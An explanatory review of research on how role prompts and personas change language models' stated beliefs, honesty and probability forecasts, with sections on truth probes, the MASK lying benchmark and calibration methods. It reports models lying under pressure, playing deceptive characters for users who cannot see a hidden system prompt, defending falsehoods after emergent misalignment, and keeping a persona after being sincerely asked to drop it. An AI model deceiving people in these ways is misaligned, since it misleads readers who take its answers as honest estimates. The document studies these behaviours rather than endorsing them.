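The 56% for emergent misalignment isn't directly comparable, because it concerns different claims. The researchers used 390 false statements in 13 categories, from Holocaust denial and praise for Stalin to simple errors such as placing Paris in Germany. The lift of +0.28 is the average for the two categories about historical atrocities. On the simple errors, Llama's lift was only +0.01, yet the misaligned models defended them at high rates. A model can therefore defend a falsehood without any visible change in how it represents the facts, so the 62% for character training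 can't establish a change of belief without the probe results.

The misaligned models do retract some statements. The misaligned Llama, for example, defended only 35% of the true statements it had made. The amount of training also doesn't explain the difference between emergent misalignment and role-play. When the researchers trained Llama on about 7,000 answers in the character of Ada Lovelace, using the same settings as for the bad medical advice, it defended 3% of her false beliefs, while the misaligned version in that comparison defended 46% of its false claims.

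Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that in-character fine-tuning selects a character the model already contains, much as the persona selection account predicts, whereas emergent misalignment changes the model's worldview. This explanation fits their results, but they didn't test it separately.

### What else the probe might be detecting

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds, and their figures give some reason to worry about this. After in-character fine-tuning, the accepted falsehoods scored 0.43 on the calibrated scale, a rise of 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38. The probe therefore placed these claims more than a third of the way to "true" before the model played any character. They may have seemed more plausible than the false statements used for calibration, or the probe may work less well on this kind of subject.

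Another problem is that several supporting analyses use a layer where the probe did no better than chance. The researchers trained the probe on plain text and then applied it to statements in chat format. It still separated true from false well at layer 56 of Llama, but not at layers 24 to 30, and these analyses use layer 30. One of them found that the fine-tuned models defended about 7% of statements with low probe scores and 27% of those with high ones. The correlation was 0.21, which would account for only about 4% of the variation even if the probe worked at that layer.

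Some of the protection gap appears even when the examples aren't about the character. On Llama at layer 30, the gap was +0.88 with examples from the character's biography, +0.67 with facts about other historical people, and +0.33 with unrelated encyclopedia facts. A good part of the effect may come from a general sense that the conversation is about the past. On Qwen, however, only the matching biography gave a positive gap.

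Joshi (2024) hypothesizes that truth probes work because training text comes from more and less truthful sources, each kind with recognizable features, and the model learns to represent which kind it is reading. A probe might then partly detect whether a statement sounds as if it came from a reliable source. This could explain why every score fell when Llama took on a historical character, including the scores of simple truths, since a Victorian naturalist is a less reliable source than an encyclopedia. That explanation is a guess, and a change of format could also have lowered the scores.

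Probes may also become less accurate when the model plays a role. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on the persona they are prompted to adopt. The paper covers traits rather than truth, but a truth probe could have the same weakness. If so, a probe might show no change under a role prompt even when there is one. Sturgeon and colleagues retrained their probes for the fine-tuned models but used the original probe for the prompted models, whose weights were unchanged.

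Behavioural tests are also limited here. According to *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, another LessWrong post, current measures can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is role-playing belief in it. The post suggests testing with harmful claims, because a model might refuse to role-play belief in them, but calls this only a slight improvement.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes an experiment that shows how hard the distinction can be to draw. Researchers trained the model on documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain claim even though the claim is false. The model then acted as if it believed the claim only when the system prompt called it Qwen3. Its answers are consistent both with having a false belief in that context and with having a true belief about a character called Qwen3 and playing that character well.

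Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B are also well behind the frontier models of 2026, which Sturgeon and colleagues did not test. A probe needs access to a model's activations, which companies with closed models don't give to outsiders. The size of the effects differed between the two models, and character training had a clearer effect on the larger one, so a much larger model's representation of the facts may not be as stable under a role prompt.

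### Playing a deceptive character

If a role prompt mostly doesn't change how the model represents the facts, a model in role often says things it represents as false. The model's activations alone don't determine whether this is lying. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a model without post-training can't literally lie, because it has no beliefs or intentions of its own and no authentic voice behind its characters. In their view, it can still play a character who lies or one who tells the truth.

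"Role play with large language models" distinguishes three ways in which a model can produce a falsehood. It can make something up, play a deceptive character, or play an honest character while relying on outdated information, as when a model trained before the 2022 World Cup final names France as the reigning champions.

Comparing a model's answers has been proposed as a way to tell whether it is making things up, playing an honest character with outdated information, or playing a deceptive character. If it is making things up, regenerating the answer several times should produce very different replies. The honest character should keep giving the same answer. The deceptive character may also be consistent within a single conversation, but it has to adapt its falsehoods to what each listener knows.

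"Role play with large language models" gives the example of a model prompted to sell cars for more than they are worth. The dishonest dealer it plays lies about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. A tester who plays both buyers can expose the deception by comparing the answers.

The same test could be applied to the campaigner. It would be stubborn or overconfident if it answered 90% to anyone who asked, but answering 90% to a member of the public and 45% to a statistician who could check would look much more like deception. The test isn't conclusive, because the sycophancy experiments found that a model also changes its answers to please different users, and it might do this without playing a liar.

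Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how post-training affects this argument. When a model has a stable default character, people can compare the role with it, so the claim that the model has no voice of its own is less convincing than it was for a raw text predictor. They also warn against taking comfort from the argument. If a model tricks someone into sending money to a real bank account, that person has lost the money even if the model was only playing a part.

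Sturgeon and colleagues point out that if a persona can change what a model represents as true, a model that contradicts itself across two contexts may have different beliefs in each and not be lying. This explanation is somewhat plausible for models after character training or emergent misalignment, but much less so for a model given an ordinary role prompt, which hardly changed the representation in their probe experiments.

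### How MASK measures lying

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treat lying as measurable in current models. Under their definition, a model lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief and intends the receiver to accept that statement as true. A model that is wrong about the poverty rate and reports the figure it believes is therefore inaccurate but honest.

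They wrote 1,500 scenarios in which telling the truth conflicts with another goal. To find out what a model believes, they asked it about the fact three times without any pressure and, for yes-or-no claims, added two indirect questions. They counted a belief only if the answers were consistent, then compared it with what the model stated under pressure. In the terms of the bus example, this method treats the default answer as the belief. Carro and colleagues took a similar approach to debaters' prior positions.

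Among the ten models in the benchmark's main list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in the fewest scenarios (26.6%) and Grok 2 in the most (63.0%). GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. None of the models shown was explicitly honest more than 46% of the time, because they often evaded the question, which doesn't count as a lie in the benchmark. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate about facts (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to lie more (a rank correlation of −0.60 with the honesty score). These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not hold for their successors.

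The automated scoring agreed with human labels on 86.4% of 150 checked examples, so a difference of a point or two between models, such as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, means little.

A serious objection is that many of these scenarios can be read as requests to play a role. When a user asks for a press statement that protects a client, the model may write what the client's spokesperson would say. The user knows that the statement speaks for the client and why it was written, so the model is no more lying to the user than a speechwriter is lying to the person who will give the speech. On this view, part of the lie rate measures how willing the model is to follow a role prompt.

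Ren and colleagues anticipated some of this by excluding obvious role-play, fiction and silly requests, such as saying that the Moon is made of cheese. They also excluded prompts that offered new evidence, because new evidence might have changed the model's belief. They report that models admitted, when asked, that they had lied, and that no single type of scenario accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies. Some types have the model mislead the user directly, so ghostwriting can't easily explain the whole result.

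However, the admissions don't answer the objection, because an actor also knows that the lines are false. The admissions support the first part of the definition, that the statement differs from the belief, but the dispute is about the second part, the intent to make someone accept the statement. Ren and colleagues didn't check each answer for intent, but relied on having written scenarios in which the text could plausibly deceive somebody.

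The safest reading of the 44.5% for GPT-4o is that the model often wrote false statements it would otherwise have denied, in situations where a reader could be misled. That is a good reason to be careful with the text, whether or not the statements count as lies. One could test the objection by following each answer with a sincere question from the same user, such as "Is that figure actually correct?" A model acting as a speechwriter would then tell the user the truth, while a model that was lying would stand by the false statement.

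MASK's definition also counts only false statements as lies, not omissions, so it misses much of what role prompts do. As in the earlier odds example, a campaigner who gives only true arguments and withholds the contrary ones can badly mislead a trusting reader without lying in MASK's sense.

### Roles the reader can't see

A model's honesty depends more on whether the reader knows about the role than on anything in the model's activations. A user who types the extreme campaigner prompt and gets 90% has asked for advocacy, so the model isn't trying to make the user accept the number as a forecast. Under the two-part definition, the answer is not a lie, even if the model would say 40% by default.

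Suppose a campaign group runs a website offering "transport advice" and puts the same instruction in a system prompt that visitors can't see. A city councillor asks how likely ridership is to rise by a third, and the model answers 90%. The text and the model's representation of the facts may be identical in the two cases, so a truth probe couldn't distinguish them. But the councillor takes the number for an honest estimate, and the campaign group is deceiving him or her. If we credit the model with intentions at all, it is taking part in the deception, because it has instructions to advocate and every sign from the question that the councillor wants a forecast.

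Definitions of lying that leave out the receiver's side lose this distinction. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes models as lying when they generate statements they believe to be false. This definition is convenient for testing lie detectors, but taken literally, it would count a villain's false dialogue in a requested short story as lying by the model. A detector built on it could flag the campaigner the user asked for and the one hidden from the user equally.

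In an intermediate case, the user who asked for the campaigner may paste the 90% figure into a leaflet without mentioning the role. The model was candid with the only person it was talking to, but the leaflet's readers are misled. The user is mainly responsible, unless the request made the plan obvious, as many of MASK's scenarios do.

Knowing which role a model is playing isn't always enough to predict how it will behave. In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave models personas such as Voldemort, Stalin and Marie Curie, and measured how firmly the model identified as the character separately from how far its answers to questions involving values drifted towards harm. GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort whether the persona came from examples, fine-tuning or a two-sentence system prompt. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version based on examples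 refused, but the version based on the system prompt gave advice in Voldemort's voice. A model playing Curie could take on her identity fully without drifting towards harm.

The researchers asked the model to step out of any character and say who it was as a language model, and some versions still answered "I am Lord Voldemort". The study didn't measure factual beliefs, but this result matters for honesty. A role is fairly harmless if the reader can end it by asking, but if it persists after a sincere request to stop, it starts to deceive even a reader who set it up, at least if that reader wanted a straight answer.

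Models differ a lot in how firmly they hold a character's identity. On a combined score from 0 to 1, Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.96 with a system prompt and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.35. Most versions had just eight samples per question, and the results depended heavily on how the question was phrased. One score fell from 0.80 to 0.00 when the researchers replaced a leading question with an open one.

A system prompt can also forbid the honest answer. Sturgeon and colleagues' prompt for Darwin told the model never to break character or mention that it was an AI or playing a role. This deceived nobody in their experiment, because only the people who wrote the prompt read the answers. On the transport advice website, the same instruction would require the model to deny its role to a councillor who asked whether 90% was its real estimate.

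## Ways to get a calibrated estimate when roles are used

Someone who wants both the free-bus campaigner's arguments and a usable forecast can first ask the model to make the case for free buses as the campaigner, then ask for the probability with no role assigned. The probe results of Sturgeon and colleagues give some reason to expect this to work. If an ordinary role prompt hardly changes how a model represents the facts, its default view should still be available once the role ends. Where the user asks for the probability may matter, because the campaigner's arguments stay in the model's context unless the user starts a new conversation.

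### Asking after the role has ended

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can set aside one-sided text it has just written. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. The researchers then announced an unrelated task, told the model not to base its answers on the essay, and asked it to rate Putin on four 7-point scales.

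The instruction to ignore the essay didn't work. In the second experiment, which had 900 runs, GPT-4o's ratings were 2.0 standard deviations above the control when it was ordered to write a favourable essay, and 1.4 below when it was ordered to write an unfavourable one. The shifts grew to 2.7 and 1.8 when the prompt said the model could choose which essay to write, though an order is closer to a role prompt. The essays clearly moved the ratings, but these figures don't show by how many points, because the standard deviation measures how much GPT-4o's answers vary between runs. If the standard deviation is a quarter of a point, a shift of 2.0 standard deviations is half a point.

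Lehr and colleagues interpret the effect of choice as an analogue of the human drive to be consistent with one's own actions. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reran the first experiment three times, with either the model or the user supplying the essay. The ratings shifted toward the essay's position in both cases, so Cummins and colleagues attribute the shift to the text in the context. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, dispute this and say they have new data against it. The dispute matters for forecasting mainly because, if Cummins and colleagues are right, pasting the campaigner's essay into a new conversation also carries over the bias.

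Newer models also change their answers after debating. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions, had pairs debate the topic without personas, then asked the same questions again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9% and gpt-oss-120b in 24.4%. On a 0-to-100 agreement scale, GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points from its first answer.

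Some of that movement may be reasonable, since each debater also read its opponent's arguments. Some could be random, because a model that answers inconsistently will appear to change position even if the debate had no effect. The random part is probably small for GPT-5, which changed only 1.7% of its answers to a different set of political questions after doing its own research. In a version where one model tried to persuade another, stated positions changed in the early rounds, so shortening the role-play may not help much.

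*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) comes closer to comparing the two places to ask, but it uses no roles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 either answered a question and elaborated on it four times in one conversation, or answered it five times in separate conversations. Claude's stated confidence fell by 3.2 points in the continued conversations and by 0.4 points across the separate ones, while the other two models' confidence hardly changed. With 15 questions per model, this is weak evidence even for Claude. The calibration figures are harder to believe, because Gemini's reported ECE fell from 0.327 to 0.005 between the first and second separate conversations. Nothing carries over between them, so the drop must be noise or a fault in the scoring.

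It can also be hard to tell whether a role has ended. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) removed personas from the system prompts of AI agents and found that the earlier conversation could sustain the identity or destabilise it. The conversation could seem to have recovered when the agent's identity had not. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that personas faded towards the default over long dialogues, and faster when the user gave the model tasks. Neither result concerns probability estimates, but both suggest that a normal tone is poor evidence that a model has returned to its default.

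A new conversation avoids these problems, so it is the better place to ask for an estimate. Ren and colleagues established a model's beliefs by repeatedly asking it neutral questions, which is a good method to follow. No published experiment seems to have compared forecasts made after a role-play in the same conversation with forecasts made in a new one, scoring both against outcomes, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

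The new conversation returns the default estimate, including any errors in it, and discards any good points the campaigner made. A user could paste in the campaigner's factual claims without the rhetoric, but they would still be one-sided. Adding the strongest claims from an opponent of free buses would help balance them.

### Averaging an optimist and a pessimist

Opposed roles can supply numbers as well as arguments. Suppose the question is whether a city's free-bus scheme will lose its funding within two years. An optimist says 5%, a pessimist says 70%, and the model's default estimate is 20%. (All three figures are invented.) The plain average of the two roles is 37.5%. Averaging their log-odds instead gives

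$$\frac{\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95}+\ln\frac{0.70}{0.30}}{2}=\frac{-2.94+0.85}{2}\approx-1.05,$$

which converts back to about 26%.

Neither average recovers the 20%, because the pessimist shifts the forecast more than the optimist does on both scales, by +50 versus −15 percentage points and by +2.23 versus −1.56 in log-odds. The pessimist's forecast would have to be about 54% for the log-odds average to equal 20%, or 35% for the plain average to do so. A user can't tell whether the two distortions cancel without knowing the default, and a user who knows the default has little need for the average. The median doesn't help either. With two roles it equals the plain average, and if the default is added as a third forecast, the median is the default whenever the roles' forecasts fall on either side of it.

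There is a respectable argument for averaging forecasts, and it is worth seeing why it doesn't rescue this one. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) builds on an old result about ensembles. For n forecasts p<sub>i</sub> with average p̄, and an outcome o,

$$(\bar p-o)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus a term for how much they disagree. This holds whether error is measured against the outcome or the true probability. Suppose the true probability is 20%, the optimist forecasts 5% and the pessimist forecasts 70%. Their squared errors are 0.0225 and 0.25, for an average of 0.136. The disagreement term is 0.106, so the average forecast has a squared error of 0.031. That is far below the members' average error, but the default forecast of 20%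 has no error in this example.

Assigning opposite sides also produces disagreement that doesn't improve the average forecast. If one role adds d to an estimate and the other subtracts d, the members' average squared error and the disagreement term both grow by d², but the average forecast doesn't change. Disagreement helps when forecasters know different things or make different mistakes, and neither may be true of two roles played by one model.

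The calibration method SteerConf asks a model for its confidence under a range of framings, from cautious to confident, and combines the answers. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* used it as a baseline on mathematics questions, where it reduced ECE from 0.351 to 0.243 in Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.195 in Qwen2.5 7B, but raised it from 0.149 to 0.463 in Llama 3.1 8B. The Brier score got worse in all three models. These framings aren't characters, and the comparison comes from researchers promoting a rival method. Still, the Llama result shows that combining opposed framings can make calibration much worse when they don't distort confidence equally.

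### Personas as a crowd of forecasters

Averaging forecasts from more personas could in principle cancel some of their errors, as it does in a human crowd. The European Central Bank experiment is the biggest trial of this idea, but its 2,368 biographies produced forecasts that barely differed. For next year's inflation, the standard deviation was six times as large among the human experts. The disagreement term in the formula is the square of the standard deviation, so the potential benefit of averaging was about 36 times as large for the experts. Iadisernia and Camassa suggest that adversarial perspectives might produce more varied forecasts. They probably would, but the example of the campaigner and his opponent shows that variety alone isn't enough.

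Osborn and colleagues found a similar pattern in job forecasts to the one in the invented example. Combining a general "Unified Researcher" persona with a specialist, such as an economics researcher, gave smaller errors than the specialist alone, but no combination did as well as the general persona alone.

Crowds of different models have a better record. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) took the median forecast of twelve models and got a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for a human crowd. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the sample was too small to show that the two were equally good. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, five forecasts per question worked best when they were spread over four models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, explains that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add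 more than a stronger one that makes the same errors as the others.

Discussion among forecasters also seems to help only when they are different models. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), three models forecast separately, then each reads all three forecasts with their reasoning and updates its own. The group's answer is the median. Each group contained either one each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or three copies of one of them. According to the survey, deliberation improves accuracy in the mixed groups but not in the groups of copies. A panel of personas is a group of copies given different roles, so this is evidence against using one. The survey also reports that giving each agent different evidence prevents herding, which suggests that giving agents different documents would help more than telling one to be an optimist and another a pessimist.

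A fair test of ten personas compares their average forecast with the average of ten default answers, rather than with a single default answer. Averaging repeated forecasts from one prompt already helps, because it removes some of the random variation between runs. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that single forecasts performed very unevenly even across 1,610 questions, and that averaging independent runs improved on them.

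### Letting a judge read both sides

Instead of averaging two numbers, a user can give both characters' arguments to a judge. Human judges seem to benefit from reading both sides. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), their Brier scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after they read a debate, but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after one-sided consultancy. This is encouraging, but 0.231 is only a little better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

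In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, groups of people who read a debate and then voted raised their accuracy from 43% to 63%, or from 46% to 65% when the votes were weighted. Weaker AI judges didn't show this improvement, and most users of role prompts would have an AI judge available rather than a group of people.

An AI judge may also respond to the wrong features of an argument. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* found that models gave more weight than people did to signals of credibility and less to emotional appeals. A campaigner who cites a transport institute might therefore have an advantage over one who describes a pensioner stranded at a bus stop, even if the institute's study is poor.

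*AIA Forecaster* suggests a more promising job for the judge. Its "supervisor" agent tries to resolve disagreements between several forecasts of the same question, and this substantially improved on simply averaging them. The forecasters weren't assigned sides, so they presumably disagreed about the facts. Two campaigners, however, disagree because the user told them to, so the supervisor would first have to work out which of their disputes are real. It seems sensible to start by asking it to list the factual claims on which they differ and then check them.

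One-sided advice doesn't always harm a person who already has an opinion. The forecasting survey describes a preregistered study in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasts even when its prompt told it to be overconfident. The study doesn't show why, but people may have used the assistant's information and discounted its tone, which is harder to do when an adviser leaves out contrary evidence.

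None of these experiments compares the judge's final answer with the default estimate of the model that wrote the arguments. Users can get that estimate without a debate, so they need this comparison to know whether the debate was worth running.

### Correcting stated confidence

The remedies so far try to remove the effect of the role. Another group tries to make a model's stated confidence more accurate in general. Fang, Zhao and colleagues, in the 2026 version of *REHEARSE*, do this by practice. The model answers 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, states its confidence c in each answer, and sees its score. With k options, the score is

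$$\log_2(kc)\ \text{if right},\qquad \log_2\frac{k(1-c)}{k-1}\ \text{if wrong},$$

multiplied by 30 for readability. With four options, 90% confidence earns 55 points for a right answer and loses 87 for a wrong one. At 99% it earns 60 and loses 187. A model that is right 70% of the time averages about 19 points per question if it says 70%, and only about 5 if it says 95%, so honest reporting pays best. Before each new question, the model rereads the full record of its 50 rounds and then reasons step by step.

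The full method cut average expected calibration error (ECE) over four models and three tests from 0.311 to 0.130. Most of the drop came from step-by-step reasoning, which lowered ECE to 0.166 without the game, while the game alone lowered it only to 0.279. Reasoning helped largely by making more answers correct. On school mathematics problems, the full method raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 13% to 82%, much closer to its high confidence. For o3-mini, which was already well calibrated, ECE fell only from 0.101 to 0.087.

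Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained the model itself to state calibrated confidence. When it stated confidence p, the reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2qp − p², which is highest at p = q. Accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The trained model's Brier score was 0.166, compared with 0.23 for stating 36% every time, so it had learned more than its average accuracy.

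*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* adjusts a model's stated confidence without changing its weights. Before the model answers, a probe uses its internal activations to predict how often it would get the question right. The researchers then shift the activations along the direction that controls stated confidence, by the amount that should make the stated confidence match the prediction. They do this in a separate pass, where the model rates its confidence without solving the problem. When the model did both at once, the internal directions for confidence and accuracy were opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63, compared with up to +0.26 when it only rated its confidence. This is consistent with the better results of answer-free confidence estimation on hard questions.

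| Method | Models | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| REHEARSE | Average of four | 0.311 → 0.130 | 0.318 → 0.166 |
| Step-by-step reasoning alone, in the same study | Average of four | 0.311 → 0.166 | 0.318 → 0.176 |
| Training with a confidence reward | One trained model | 0.383 → 0.049 | 0.504 → 0.166 |
| Probe and steering | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 → 0.037 | 0.084 → 0.024 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.351 → 0.033 | 0.159 → 0.021 |
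| | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 → 0.107 | 0.167 → 0.035 |

The rows use different questions, so they don't rank the methods. The Brier scores for steering are also low for a technical reason. They seem to compare confidence with the share of 50 attempts that succeeded, which leaves out the unavoidable error from not knowing how a single attempt will turn out. (The paper claims a four- to sevenfold reduction in ECE, but its own figures range from 3.4 to 10.6.)

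None of the main experiments in these three studies assigns the model a role, and there are reasons to doubt that the gains would carry over to role prompts. A record of past overconfidence gives the default assistant a reason to lower its confidence estimates, but an extreme campaigner isn't trying to be well calibrated. Training with a confidence reward mostly shapes the character that answers during training. If the persona selection account is right, a prompt that selects a very different character could lose some of that caution. Steering might hold up better, because it sets the estimate from the model's activations, regardless of what the character would say. But the probe was trained on activations recorded without a role, so it might be less accurate when the model is playing one. All three methods also correct confidence in answers to exam questions, which is a different task from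 forecasting bus fares.

There is little evidence that simpler instructions help. The Swiss legal prompts included instructions to be balanced, but the summaries were still one-sided. In debates, stating the 50% baseline helped mostly because it gave the model the answer. Schoenegger and colleagues found that neither telling forecasters about a scoring rule nor using a "premortem" prompt changed accuracy significantly.

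### Measuring a role's effect on one's own question

The effect varies so much between models and questions that a user with a decision to make is better off measuring it. The following procedure needs only ordinary access to the model and about a hundred short conversations.

1. Write a question with a threshold and a date, such as whether bus journeys will rise by at least a third within two years. Write the reverse question too.
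2. Ask for the default estimate in 20 new conversations. Use the reverse question in half of them and subtract those answers from 100%.
3. Repeat this with a neutral paragraph as long as the role prompt, and with the same instruction about whether to reason first.
4. Repeat it with the role, and again with the opposed role. Change nothing else.
5. At the end of each role conversation, end the role and ask for the model's own estimate.
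6. Convert the answers to log-odds, capping any 0% or 100%, and subtract the default average from each of the others.

Suppose the average forecast is 40% by default, 41% with the neutral paragraph, 78% with the campaigner role, and 60% in the same conversation after the role has ended. Nearly all of the campaigner's 38-point shift then comes from the role, not the added length. After the role ends, the average is still 20 points above the default because the campaigner's text remains in the conversation, and a forecast from a new conversation would avoid this effect. If the answers in each condition have a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between two averages of 20 answers each has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a shift of less than 5 points could easily be chance.

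A user who plans a long conversation should repeat the measurement later in it, because *Persistent Personas?* found that a model's behaviour in the first round doesn't represent its behaviour over many rounds. To learn whether the role makes forecasts better or worse, the user must run the same steps on a large set of resolved questions and compare the Brier scores.
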